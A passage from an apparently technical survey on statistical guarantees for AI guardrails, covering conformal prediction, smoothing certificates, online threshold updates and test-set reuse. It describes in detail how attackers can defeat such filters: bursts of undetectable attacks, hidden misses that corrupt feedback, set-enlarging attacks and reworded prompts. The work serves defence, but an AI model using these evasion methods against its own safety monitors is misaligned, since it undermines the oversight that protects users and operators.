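| Method | Noisy copies per image | Budget 0.12 | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ | 256 | 10 | – | – |
| RSCP+ with reshaped scores | 256 | 2.3 | – | – |
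| CAS | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| BinCP | 2,000 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| RCP1 | 1 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 10 |

RCP1's sets are larger than those BinCP gives with 2,000 copies, but about the same size as those it gives with 64 to 128 copies. With a large vision model, RCP1 processed 5,000 ImageNet images in under three minutes, while BinCP with 128 copies took almost six hours.

The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. In the exact versions of the earlier methods, if the set for the clean image contains the true answer, so does the set for every altered version. RCP1 guarantees coverage only on average over the noise, which it redraws for each query, so an attacker who resubmits the same altered image has a new chance of causing a miss each time. Reusing the same noise would not help, because an attacker who knew the noise could tailor the change to it, which the RCP1 paper acknowledges can break coverage.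 BinCP has a milder form of the problem, since its sampling error can cause a miss on any attempt.

### Weaker promises at a lower price

Probabilistically robust conformal prediction, which Jeary and colleagues contrast with their own method, assumes that the changes come from a known distribution and aims to cover only most of them. This suits accidental disturbances such as camera noise, but an attacker looks for the exceptions. If one change in a hundred removes the true answer from the set, random noise will rarely produce it, while a search guided by the model's outputs may find it quickly.

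A defender can also run known attacks on the calibration cases and calibrate on the results. Recalibrating this way restored coverage in the experiment with invented peers. Suppose the defender runs five attacks on each calibration case and records the highest score the true answer reaches. These scores are exchangeable with the highest score the same five attacks would produce on a new clean case, so coverage holds even if the attacker picks among the five after seeing the threshold. The highest score from known attacks can't exceed the verified maximum that VRCP uses, so the sets are never larger than VRCP's. But the guarantee doesn't cover a sixth attack that pushes the score higher.

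*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) applies a similar trade to certificates that cover a single answer instead of a set. A standard smoothing certificate takes about 2,000 passes through the model per image to confirm that no change within the budget would alter the model's answer. ProxC replaces it with a simple test that needs less computation, such as checking whether the model's confidence exceeds some level. Conformal calibration sets that level so that, on average, the test accepts an answer the attacker has changed for at most a share α of inputs. The calibration inputs need no labels, and only the clean inputs have to be exchangeable.

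On ImageNet with a budget of 0.14 and α = 0.05, full smoothing certified 70% of images. ProxC certified 56%, with a measured error of 2.3%. ProxC needed one pass for the certificate and 50 more to determine the answer. When the defender ran the full certificate on the images ProxC had rejected, the certified share rose to 72%, with an average of 829 passes.

Like CORA's bound on harmful actions, the 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so if ProxC approves 56% of them, up to 8.9% of the approved answers could be wrong. The limit is also an average over clean inputs, so an attacker who alters only a vulnerable 5% of images could have every altered answer approved.

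### Attacks that enlarge the sets

Robust coverage limits misses but not set size. An attacker can instead lower the scores of wrong answers until they enter the set. If a system refers every set with more than one answer to a person, the attack overloads the reviewers. A guardrail that blocks an input whenever "attack" is in the set would block harmless messages that an attacker had altered.

The smoothing bound limits this damage too, because it applies in both directions. An attack can lower a wrong answer's converted score by at most ε/σ, and the robust threshold is ε/σ above the ordinary one. A wrong answer can therefore enter the set only if its clean score is no more than 2ε/σ above the ordinary threshold. In the worked example, the ordinary set contains answers with an average probability of at least 20%, and the robust set contains those with at least 9%. The attacker can force in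 only answers with a clean probability of at least 3.3%. A developer can estimate the worst case before deployment by counting how many answers each clean image would keep at that cutoff.

The same kind of attack can increase the defender's computation when ProxC has the full certificate as a fallback, because each additional image that ProxC rejects requires 1,950 extra passes.

### Budgets for text

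Applying these guarantees to a language model requires a way to measure the distance between messages. One candidate is the number of tokens (the word fragments that the model reads) that the attacker inserts or deletes. The ProxC paper uses this as an example of an asymmetric budget. If the attacker can insert tokens, the defender has to consider which original messages could be recovered by deleting tokens from the received one. If the received message has 200 tokens and three of them were inserted, there are about 1.3 million ways to choose which three to remove.

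Smoothing avoids checking them one by one. Suppose a guardrail scores many random excerpts of a message, keeping each token with probability q, and averages the scores. If the attacker has inserted k tokens, an excerpt contains none of them with probability (1−q)^k, and such excerpts have the same distribution as excerpts of the clean message. The insertion can therefore change the average score by at most

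1 − (1−q)^k

If each excerpt keeps a tenth of the tokens, three inserted tokens can change the average by at most 0.27, but sixteen can change it by up to 0.81, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. To limit the change to 0.15 for sixteen inserted tokens, each excerpt must keep only a hundredth of the tokens (q = 0.01). An excerpt of a 200-token message would then contain two tokens on average, too few for a guardrail to recognize most attacks.

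Published experiments with discrete data also use small budgets. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski tested BinCP on a collection of scientific papers that represents each paper by the words it contains. They allowed the attacker to add at most one word and remove at most three.

Real attacks on language models are often much larger by this measure. A paraphrase can replace nearly every token without changing the request. A role-play can surround the request with hundreds of new tokens, and a new conversation has no original message to measure from. A budget large enough to include paraphrases and role-plays would also include messages with a different meaning, for which the true answer would change. Even a small budget can include such messages, since inserting "not" can reverse an instruction. Measuring distance in the model's internal representation doesn't clearly solve this, because the model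 under attack would then determine which messages count as close. A budget that covers only the question also misses attacks through the surrounding context.

The guarantee also needs a clean input. For the guardrail, this would be an attack of the kind found in the calibration set, and the change would be its disguise, such as added harmless text. The guarantee could then cover an attacker who disguises a familiar attack within the budget, but not one who writes a new kind of attack, even a very short one.

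An operator can sometimes enforce a budget, for example when outsiders can write only in a field of limited length. But even a strict limit may leave the attacker enough room. Ray misled most of the filters with a false note of approval only 16 tokens long.

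## Updating the threshold online against an arbitrary sequence

Online conformal prediction adjusts the threshold after every round so that the share of misses over a long sequence ends up close to α, without assuming a budget or anything else about the inputs. But the guarantee covers only the long run, and the defender has to learn after each round whether the prediction set contained the true answer.

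### The update and its proof

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the approach. In the version that Angelopoulos and colleagues analyse, the update changes the threshold itself:

r(t+1) = r(t) + η · (miss(t) − α)

Here r(t) is the threshold in round t, and miss(t) is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With step size η, a miss raises the threshold by η(1−α), which makes later sets larger, and a success lowers it by ηα. At α = 0.10, one miss raises the threshold as much as nine successes lower it, so the threshold stays level only if one round in ten is a miss.

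The proof needs scores between 0 and some maximum B, and a starting threshold in the same range.

1. The threshold can't move far outside that range. At B or above, the set contains every answer, so a miss is impossible and the threshold falls. Below 0, the set is empty, so a miss is certain and the threshold rises. It can overshoot by one step at most, so it always stays between −ηα and B + η(1−α), a range of width B + η.
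2. When we add up the updates over T rounds, all the intermediate thresholds cancel. This leaves r(T+1) − r(1) = η · (number of misses − αT).
3. The left side can't exceed B + η in size. Dividing by ηT gives the guarantee:

|miss rate − α| ≤ (B + η)/(ηT)

This argument doesn't use probability, so the bound holds for every sequence, even if an attacker picks each input knowing the threshold and all earlier results. The bound also holds if the score function changes between rounds, for example after a patch, provided its values stay between 0 and B.

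Gibbs and Candès originally adjusted the target miss rate instead, and used it to pick a threshold from recent scores. They tested this on daily stock price volatility with a 90% coverage target. With a constant target miss rate, the prediction sets failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive version, coverage averaged over two-year windows stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. For their step size of 0.005, the theory guarantees only that average coverage over 1,000 rounds is within 18 percentage points of the target, and coverage on the stock data was much closer than that.

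Some methods described as online lack this guarantee. In *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, Zhang and Kang compute a running risk bound for language-model agents from the latest 100 results. Their analysis assumes that results far apart in time are nearly independent, but an adaptive attacker can violate that assumption. Their update also makes no correction when the bound fails. Even without an attacker, measured coverage was about 94% for a 95% target.

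### Twelve misses in a row

One example is a guardrail with α = 0.10, η = 0.05, B = 1 and a starting threshold of 0.5. Each round is one attack, and its score is again one minus its suspicion rating. Over 1,000 attacks, the miss rate can differ from 10% by at most 1.05/50, or 2.1 percentage points.

Suppose an attacker finds an attack that the guardrail rates as not suspicious at all, so its score is 1, the worst possible. The attacker then sends it every time.

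- In rounds 1 to 12 the attack gets through. Each miss raises the threshold by 0.045, from 0.5 to 1.04.
- In rounds 13 to 21 the guardrail blocks it. Each success lowers the threshold by 0.005, until it reaches 0.995.
- In round 22 the attack gets through again and the threshold returns to 1.04. From then on, one attack in ten succeeds.

After 1,000 rounds, 110 attacks have succeeded, so the miss rate is 11.0%, well within the bound. But whenever the guardrail blocks this attack, its threshold is at least 1 and the prediction set is vacuous, so the guardrail also blocks every harmless message. In the remaining rounds it blocks any message with a suspicion rating of 0.005 or more, which leaves the service practically unusable.

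An attacker who prefers to keep the service open can concentrate the misses in bursts. Blatant attacks, which score 0, get blocked and lower the threshold. Once the threshold reaches 0, the attacker switches to the undetectable attack and gets 23 through in a row, which raises the threshold to 1.035. Another 207 blatant attacks bring it back to 0. Each cycle has 23 misses in 230 rounds, exactly 10%. Every miss has equal weight in the average, so the attacker can save the most damaging attacks for the burst.

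The same telescoping argument limits how long a burst can be. Any n consecutive rounds contain at most αn + (B+η)/η misses, which here is 0.1n + 21. The update does not detect a change of attack, but an operator could add an alarm that does.

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that a defender can get the right long-run coverage without looking at the data, by answering "everything" in 90% of rounds and "nothing" in the other 10%. A guardrail that did this would block all messages for nine rounds and let all of them through in the tenth. Under the worst-score attack, adaptive conformal inference settles into almost the same pattern. Long-run coverage alone is therefore no evidence that a guardrail can tell attacks from harmless messages.

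### Smaller steps and stricter quotas

Constant steps make coverage unstable even without an attacker. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, when the data are independent draws from one distribution, the chance of covering the next case never settles at 90% and keeps returning to values arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1.

Steps that shrink over time fix this. If they shrink at a suitable rate, such as η(t) = t^(−0.6), and the score function stabilizes, coverage converges to the target. The bound on the miss rate becomes (B + η(1))/(η(T) · T), which tightens more slowly, and the method also becomes slower to react. The table compares this schedule with a constant step of 0.05, for an attacker who switches to the worst score when the threshold is at 0.5.

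| Rounds before the attack | Constant step: bound on the deviation | Constant step: misses in a row | Shrinking step: bound on the deviation | Shrinking step: misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 points | 12 | 12.6 points | about 36 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 points | 12 | 5.0 points | about 140 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 points | 12 | 2.0 points | about 560 |

A long quiet period thus helps an attacker who waits.

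In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) work out how much of this trade-off is unavoidable. They compare each method with an ideal one that knows the distribution and misses with probability exactly α in every round, and count the rounds in which exactly one of the two covers the true answer.

Even the ideal method's total number of misses varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(α(1−α)T), or 30 misses in 10,000 rounds at α = 0.10. A method that keeps its total closer to αT than this must repeatedly depart from good thresholds to offset chance variation. If the permitted deviation in the miss rate shrinks like T^(−β), regret on independent data grows at least like T^max(1/2, β). For β up to 1/2, the constraint does not raise this growth rate, because learning the distribution already incurs regret of about √T. Constant step sizes correspond to β = 1,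 where regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

For β up to 1/2, Gui and colleagues achieve the lowest possible rate with a simple procedure that uses the ordinary conformal threshold and overrides it only when needed to keep the number of misses within the permitted range. Shrinking steps are less efficient. At β = 1/2 their rate is T^(3/4), which for 10,000 rounds gives 1,000 instead of 100, ignoring constant factors.

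The efficient procedure is best suited to data that are usually benign. If the permitted deviation is 1/√T, the method may be 100 misses over target after 10,000 rounds. An attacker who begins sending undetectable attacks at that point could get about 110 through before the override takes effect.

Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, studies a stricter rule, under which the number of misses after each round t must not exceed αt. At α = 0.10, the first nine sets must be vacuous regardless of the data, so the earliest possible miss is in round 10. This prevents the opening run of 12 misses. But unused misses carry over, so an attacker who starts with 200 blatant attacks can build up a quota of 20 misses. Liu notes that the rule does not control coverage within a moving window.

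On independent data, the rule adds little to the average set size. Liu measures the total extra set size over T rounds, compared with the best method that has no quota. The smallest achievable total grows like log T if only the total at a known end date matters, like T^(1/3) if the expected excess has to stay low at every point along the way, and like √T if the excess is measured at its worst point in hindsight. All three grow more slowly than T, so the average excess per round goes to zero. These rates assume independent data. Against an attacker, the quota still holds, but the extra set size may be much larger.

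### Coverage within groups and threshold levels

Bastani and colleagues require correct coverage at every threshold level, which rules out the "everything or nothing" strategy. For example, about 90% of the rounds in which the method used a threshold between 0.30 and 0.31 must be covered. The strategy fails this requirement because coverage is 0% in rounds with an empty set and 100% in rounds with a vacuous set.

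Coverage must also be right at every threshold level within each group of inputs that the defender names beforehand. A guardrail's groups might be languages, message lengths or types of encoding, and they may overlap. In each round, the method only has to check a list of candidate thresholds and the coverage records for the input's groups.

For a group that appears n times at some threshold level, the deviation from the target shrinks roughly like 1/√n. Even a method with exactly the right miss probability would show this much random variation. An earlier algorithm had a bound of roughly √T/n, where T is the total number of rounds. For a group with 400 rounds out of 40,000, the earlier bound is 50 percentage points and the newer one is 5, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The newer guarantee holds with high probability against an adaptive attacker who knows the score function and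 all previous rounds.

Like separate certificates for known families of attacks, this protects only the groups that the developer has named.

Correct coverage at every threshold level doesn't prevent bursts either. In the 230-round cycle, the threshold falls in steps of 0.005 and rises in steps of 0.045. Every stretch of width 0.045 therefore contains nine successes and one miss, so coverage is exactly 90% at every level except at the ends of the range. Group-wise coverage would prevent this pattern only if a named group separated the blatant attacks from the undetectable ones.

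### How small the sets can be

No update rule can give informative sets when the true answer always has the worst score, because any threshold high enough to include that answer includes all the others. The interesting case is when small sets would have been possible in hindsight. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) studies a simplified version in which the method outputs an interval between 0 and 1 each day and then receives a number. The benchmark is the shortest fixed interval that would have contained a fraction 1−α of all T numbers.

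If the numbers arrive in random order, the method can match the benchmark's length while its miss rate exceeds α by only about √(log T / T). For T = 10,000 days, that is about 3 percentage points, ignoring constant factors.

Worst-case order is much harder. An attacker can begin with numbers packed closely together and then spread them out in stages. At each stage the method can't tell whether the new numbers are exceptions or the start of a wider pattern. Srinivas's algorithm keeps its interval until the interval has missed more than αT of the numbers so far. It then finds the shortest interval that would have stayed within this limit and stretches it by a factor μ. Each replacement can cost another αT misses, and the number of replacements depends on how many times the interval can grow by a factor μ before it fills the whole range. Up to a constant factor, the total is

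αT · log(1/w) / log(μ)

where w is the smallest interval length that matters. With w = 0.001 and μ = 5, the multiplier is 4.3, so a 10% target could turn into a miss rate of around 43%. Allowing intervals 32 times the best length reduces the multiplier to 2. Srinivas proves that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor if its longest interval has to respect the same limit, even if it randomizes and the attacker has to fix the sequence in advance.

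Any algorithm that limits interval length on every sequence must make more than αT misses on some sequence of independent draws, again by a multiplicative factor. Protecting against the worst case can therefore cause extra misses even when nobody attacks.

This seems to conflict with the result of Gui and colleagues, whose procedure satisfies a long-run constraint on every sequence without worsening its rate on independent data. But they don't limit set size under attack, so their procedure can always stop the misses by returning a vacuous set. Srinivas's limit on length rules this out.

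### When successful attacks go unreported

All of these methods require feedback on whether each round was a miss. A guardrail's operator can review the messages it blocked, but successful attacks often go unlabeled, and stolen data may not turn up for months, if ever.

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, analyse the threshold update when some reports are wrong. Let H be the number of hidden misses, which the reports describe as successes, and F the number of false reports of a miss. After T rounds,

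|miss rate − α| ≤ (B+η)/(ηT) + |F − H|/T + max{αH, (1−α)F}/T

The first term is the error with perfect feedback, and it shrinks as before. The second is the imbalance between the two kinds of wrong report, which partly cancel because they push the threshold in opposite directions. The third covers the threshold's drift outside its normal range. Correct reports always bring a threshold above B back down, but a false report of a miss can push it up further.

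If the only errors are hidden misses, we can work out the long-run miss rate directly. Suppose the reports hide a share q of all misses. The update steers the reported miss rate to α, but the reports contain only a share 1−q of the true misses. So (1−q) times the true miss rate approaches α, and

true miss rate → α/(1−q)

Hiding half of the misses doubles the miss rate, from 10% to 20%. With 100 hidden misses per 1,000 rounds, the last two terms of Wang and colleagues' bound allow a deviation of 11 percentage points, close to the actual 10. The formula holds as long as q is below 1−α. If q is 1−α or higher, too few misses remain visible to keep the threshold up, and eventually every attack succeeds.

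This calculation counts a hidden miss as a success, as happens when an operator assumes that no report means no miss. In many guardrails, an unnoticed attack would look like an ordinary harmless message and cause no update. The updates from caught attacks and reported misses then balance at a true miss rate of α/(α + (1−q)(1−α)), which is somewhat lower.

| Share of misses hidden | True miss rate if they count as successes | True miss rate if they cause no update |
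|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 18% |
| 80% | 50% | 36% |
| 90% | 100% | 53% |

Attackers can influence q by choosing attacks that leave no trace. If every successful attack stays hidden and counts as a success for the guardrail, the threshold in the running example falls from 0.5 to 0 in 100 rounds, which is worse than keeping it fixed at 0.5.

Wang and colleagues propose a filter that uses the known outcome when the threshold makes it certain and the reported outcome otherwise. If the threshold is at B or above, the set contains every answer, so a reported miss must be false. If the threshold is below 0, the set is empty and the round must be a miss. The filter removes the drift term from the bound, and the imbalance term counts only errors made while the threshold is in its normal range.

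In the running example, 1,000 hidden misses would lower an unfiltered threshold from 0.5 to −4.5. Even if all reports were correct from then on, it would take 100 more misses to bring the threshold back to 0. With the filter, the threshold never falls below −0.005. But once it has reached 0, it never rises above 0.04 while the attacker hides every miss. The guardrail then blocks only inputs with a suspicion rating of at least 0.96, so the filter speeds up recovery but does little to stop the attack.

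Wang's group tested the filter on random errors that flip each report with the same probability p, using 10,000 images from 100 classes and a 90% coverage target. Unlike hidden misses, random flips raise the threshold, because successes are nine times as common as misses and so most flips produce false reports of a miss. The update steers the reported miss rate to α, so the true miss rate approaches (α−p)/(1−2p). At p = 0.05 the true rate is 5.6%, and at p = 0.10 or above it is zero. In the tests, coverage without the filter likewise approached 100% as p increased, and the sets grew to nearly all 100 classes. The filter made the sets much smaller, but coverage remained above the target.

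A second repair estimates the error rate and corrects for it. The method deliberately returns vacuous sets in some rounds and empty sets in others, so it knows the true outcome and can check the reports. With 50 such rounds at the start, coverage stayed close to 90% and the sets were only slightly larger than with perfect feedback. In a guardrail, about five of those rounds would deliberately let an attack through. An attacker who influences the reports could also behave honestly during the checks. A version with regular checks can handle errors chosen by an adversary, but its guarantee is useful only if the pattern of errors rarely changes between checks.

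### Learning from some of the labels

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) considers an adaptive attacker and a defender who sees the true answer only when the prediction set contains it. Otherwise, the defender learns only that the set missed it.

The method treats the choice of threshold as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who repeatedly chooses among slot machines and sees only the result of the machine just played. Here each candidate threshold is a machine. After a success, the defender knows the true answer's score and can work out how every other threshold would have done. After a miss, the defender knows that every lower threshold would also have missed, but not which higher ones would have covered the answer. The method uses this information about the other thresholds to update its loss estimates,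 then draws the next threshold at random, favouring those with low estimated losses but occasionally trying each of the others.

The loss is α + α(1−α) for a success and 1 − α(1−α) for a miss, plus a small term for set size that fades on long sequences. The method's regret is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best single threshold. Yang and colleagues use the regret to bound how far the miss rate exceeds α. Written out in full, however, one remainder term in their bound equals that excess, so the inequality places no limit on it. A more useful bound follows from the losses themselves. The candidates include a threshold that always gives the vacuous set and so never misses, and every miss costs (1−α)(1−2α) more than a success. Ignoring the small term for set size, we get

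number of misses ≤ regret / ((1−α)(1−2α))

With K candidate thresholds, the regret per round over T rounds shrinks like √(K ln K / T), so the miss rate eventually falls below α, even against an adaptive attacker. But the guarantee takes many rounds to become useful. In an image experiment with K = 200, T = 50,000 and α = 0.15, the main term of the regret bound allows a miss rate of 60%, and reducing that to 10% would take about 1.8 million rounds. The measured rate approached the 15% target, and Yang and colleagues suspect that their analysis is loose.

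The inequality also implies that on very long sequences the miss rate approaches zero instead of α, which requires larger sets than a miss rate of α would. This may be why, in a regression test with only 20 thresholds, the method missed less often than its 10% target and gave wider sets than a method with full feedback. In the tests, the score function or the mix of inputs changed over time, but no attacker responded to the method.

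This method still needs to know in every round whether the prediction set missed the true label, so it doesn't help when nobody notices the attack. It would suit an operator who hears about each successful attack but can't identify the technique.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) assumes no feedback on the predictions a system acts on. In each round, the method queries the true label with a small probability ε and otherwise outputs a prediction set. The label shows what loss every candidate threshold would have had in that round. The method multiplies these losses by 1/ε to account for the rounds without a label.

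With M candidate thresholds and ε = T^(−1/3), expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3)

where β is a level the defender sets. Rounds with a label request count as misses in this figure, which is cautious for a guardrail that hands those inputs to a human reviewer. With 32 thresholds and 10,000 rounds, the method requests labels for 4.6% of inputs, and coverage can be up to 22 points below β. With a million rounds, it needs labels for 1% and the gap is at most 5 points.

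Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a small classifier that labeled prompts to a language model as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. The classifier was trained only on plainly worded prompts. Its accuracy was 79% on new prompts of that kind and 59% on 6,404 prompts reworded to evade safeguards. With β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, coverage on the reworded prompts was 72%, and the sets contained an average of 3.0 of the 14 labels. The formula guarantees coverage of at least 48%. Adaptive conformal inference, which received the label after every prediction, gave smaller sets at similar coverage, but the difference was small given that the new method received only about 5% of the labels.

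The guarantee requires the attacker to fix the whole sequence in advance. The attacker may know the classifier and the algorithm but may not react to results. The test met this condition, since the prompts came from an existing dataset.

Random checks can also work against an attacker who does react, if we combine them with the simple threshold update. Suppose the operator reviews everything the guardrail blocks and a random share ε of what it lets through. A blocked attack lowers the threshold by ηα as usual. An attack that the operator finds among the allowed messages raises it by η(1−α)/ε, and unreviewed messages have no effect. If the operator decides at random which messages to review after the attacker has sent them, the updates are correct on average, whatever the attacker has learned from earlier rounds. The telescoping argument then gives

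expected misses ≤ αT + B/η + (1−α)/ε

With α = 0.10, η = 0.005, B = 1 and a 5% review rate, this allows an expected miss rate of 12.2% over 10,000 attacks. However, bursts become longer. Starting from a threshold of 0.5, the operator has to find six successful attacks before the guardrail blocks everything, and by then an average of about 120 undetectable attacks will have got through. Reviewers also have to recognize the attacks they check. If they overlook half of them, the long-run miss rate rises to 18%.

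## When the model is patched between tests

After finding a successful attack, developers usually retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or add a filter, rather than only adjusting a threshold. They then have to decide whether the earlier bound on attack success still applies. That bound describes one model, one distribution of attacks and one judge (the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded), and changing any of them can invalidate it.

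### What each kind of patch changes

New weights change the model, even if the new version is closely related to the old one. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, replaced the language model in a question-answering service with a smaller one from the same family. The target miss rate was 10%. The new model missed 15.4% of answers with a threshold calibrated on the old model's scores, and 8.9% with a threshold calibrated on fresh data.

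Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, also counts as changing the model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies classifiers that check a chatbot's answers for safety. The certificates hold only while the chatbot's weights, sampling settings, system prompt and mix of user prompts stay the same. Patching the chatbot therefore invalidates the classifier's certificate even if the classifier is unchanged, because it now checks different answers.

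A patch can change the attack distribution too. Some attack programs rewrite their text after reading the model's replies, so they would produce different attacks against the patched model. The developer has to rerun these programs because the saved texts are tailored to the old version.

Changing only a filter's threshold does less damage to the guarantee, because the scores stay the same. A stricter threshold can't let through more of the same attacks, so the old upper bound on the missed-attack rate still holds. For a looser threshold, the developer can recount the misses from the saved scores. A developer who picks the threshold after looking at those scores needs a bound that covers every threshold at once, such as the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With 300 attacks and 95% confidence, the true missed-attack rate at any threshold is at most 7.1 percentage points above the observed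 rate.

If the developer replaces the judge, the new judge can regrade the saved answers. A patch can also make an unchanged judge less accurate, for instance if the model now opens with a refusal and then complies. If the judge recognizes only half of the successes, a test of 300 attacks in which it flags none bounds the true success rate at 2.0% instead of 1.0%. Mouzouni points out that grading more answers doesn't reduce this kind of systematic error.

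### Retesting on the attacks that prompted the patch

Suppose 30 of 300 attacks succeed. The developer studies those 30, writes a patch that blocks them and runs all 300 again, and none succeeds. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper bound of 1.0%, but it assumes that the developer chose the patch without using the 300 attacks.

How much the patch helped depends on how many different tricks the attacks use. If three equally common tricks account for all the successes, the 30 successes almost certainly include all three, and a patch that stops them cuts the success rate from 10% to zero. If there are 1,000 equally common tricks, the 30 successes include only about 30 of them, and a patch that stops those cuts the rate from 10% to 9.7%. The retest shows no successes either way. With 300 fresh attacks, the developer would expect no successes in the first case and about 29 in the second.

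The original successes hint at which case is closer to the truth. If nearly all of them used different tricks, many more probably remain undiscovered.

### What it costs to reuse a test set

Fresh attacks are expensive, so developers want to test many patches on the same set. They can do this validly if they count every patch they might have ended up testing. As with the candidates in CPS, each of K such patches gets an equal share of the 5% error probability, and a patch that stops all 300 attacks has the bound

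success rate ≤ 1 − (0.05/K)^(1/300)

As before, this gives 1.0% for a single patch and 2.0% for twenty fixed in advance.

Suppose the developer writes each of twenty patches after learning whether the earlier ones passed or failed. The first patch is fixed. There are two possible second patches, one for a pass and one for a failure, then four possible third patches, and so on up to 2^19 possible twentieth patches. That makes 2^20 − 1 possible patches in total, or about a million. The developer could in principle have written all of these before the test, and the 300 attacks determine only which ones the developer uses. Dividing the 5% among the 2^20 possible sequences of results gives a bound of 5.5%.

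Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if the developer has learned k bits from the test set, the chance of a misleading result on the next test is at most 2^k times what it would be on fresh data. This bound holds however cleverly the developer uses those bits.

Test results reveal less when most of them are the same. If testing stops at the first pass, every earlier result was a failure, so only one sequence of twenty patches is possible and the bound returns to 2.0%. If testing stops at the third failure, 1,350 patches are possible. Dwork's group used this idea to build SparseValidate, a procedure that answers yes or no and stops after a set number of failures.

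| How the developer chose the patch | Patches to allow for | Bound after no successes in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, tested on fresh attacks | 1 | 1.0% |
| Twenty patches, fixed in advance | 20 | 2.0% |
| Up to twenty, chosen from pass or fail, stopping at the third failure | 1,350 | 3.3% |
| Twenty, chosen from pass or fail | about 2^20 | 5.5% |
| Twenty, chosen from the exact number of successes | about 301^19 | 31% |
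| One 80-bit patch, written after reading the attacks | 2^80 | 18% |

The pass-or-fail rows require the developer to write patches from a separate collection of attacks, without reading the test attacks or learning which of them succeeded.

The last row covers a developer who has read everything. The bound must allow for every patch the developer could have written, so longer patches give looser bounds. Lamb and colleagues compress one adjustment to an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier into 80 bits. On a dataset of about 300,000 examples, adjustments of this type had certified error rates of 17% to 23%, even though training and certification used the same examples. Ordinary fine-tuning produced much longer adjustments, and its bound was 100%. Written instructions are also long by this measure. A 100-character instruction at 8 bits per character takes 800 bits, which raises the bound in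 the 300-attack example to 84%.

A simpler option is to give each patch its own part of the test set. With twenty patches, each would face 15 attacks, and even if a patch stopped all 15, the upper bound on the attack success rate would still be 18%.

### The reusable holdout and CRISP

A developer learns little about how to improve a model from pass-or-fail answers. Dwork's group therefore designed Thresholdout, a reusable holdout that can return numbers. For each patch, it compares the success rate on training attacks with the rate on held-out attacks. If the two are close, within a slightly randomized tolerance, it returns the training rate, which the developer already knew. Otherwise it returns the held-out rate with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of tests can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as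 long as the number of large discrepancies grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticizes this limit and proposes releasing only yes-or-no answers.

With the constants in the original theorem, the guarantee requires about 4.5 million held-out attacks for twenty tests accurate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Drawing a separate fresh sample for each test would take about 27,000 attacks in total. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) tightened bounds of this kind and found that they still improve on separate samples only when the dataset and the number of tests are both large. One reason is that the bounds must hold even for an analyst who deliberately tries to overfit.

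Their alternative, Guess-and-Check, accepts an estimate from any source and checks it against held-out data. Jawad and colleagues' search procedure, CRISP, uses a version of it. In each round, a language model rewrites one certified set of guardrail instructions to block fewer harmless inputs and one uncertified set to miss fewer attacks. The model's examples come only from the training data. Each rewritten version then goes through up to three steps.

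1. **Guess.** The software computes a Clopper–Pearson bound from the training attacks. If this exceeds α, the version stays uncertified, and the software doesn't consult the held-out attacks.
2. **Check.** Otherwise, the software computes the same bound from the held-out attacks. If the training bound is higher, it releases the training bound, so the search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. **Round.** If the check fails, the software releases the held-out miss rate, rounded down to a coarse grid, plus the margin from the guess. It also records a failure.

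The proof again draws the tree of possible histories in advance, but gives the branches unequal shares of the error probability δ. After i checks, f of them failures, the next check gets

β = δ · c(i) · c(f) / H, where c(j) = 6/(π²(j+1)²)

H is the number of ways to place f failures among i checks, multiplied by the number of grid values available at each failure. The shares add up to at most δ, however long the search lasts.

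Successful checks add little to the held-out bound. With 300 held-out attacks, no misses and δ = 0.05, the bound at the twentieth check is 3.3% if all earlier checks succeeded. If one of them failed and released a value from a grid of 51, the bound is 5.9%.

The budget runs out when a check fails and the margin from the guess is too narrow to cover the held-out sampling error, which is √(ln(2/β)/(2m)) for m held-out attacks. No grid is then coarse enough to hide the data and still give a valid bound, so CRISP stops and deploys the certified version that lets through the largest share of harmless traffic. On BIPIA, with 903 held-out attacks and δ = 0.10, the required margin starts at 4.7 percentage points. Instructions that miss none of the 301 training attacks have a margin of 1.1 points, so a single failed check, even the first, would end the search.

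A small training set can make the search useless even earlier. With Deepset's 58 training attacks and α = 0.10, even instructions that miss none of the attacks would have a training bound of 10.6% after four successful checks, so CRISP could certify nothing more.

Most of the improvement came early. In one run on BIPIA at α = 0.20, a single rewrite produced a certified guardrail that let through 50% of harmless test inputs. After ten rounds the figure was 83%, and another thirty rounds didn't improve it.

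### A new certificate for each period

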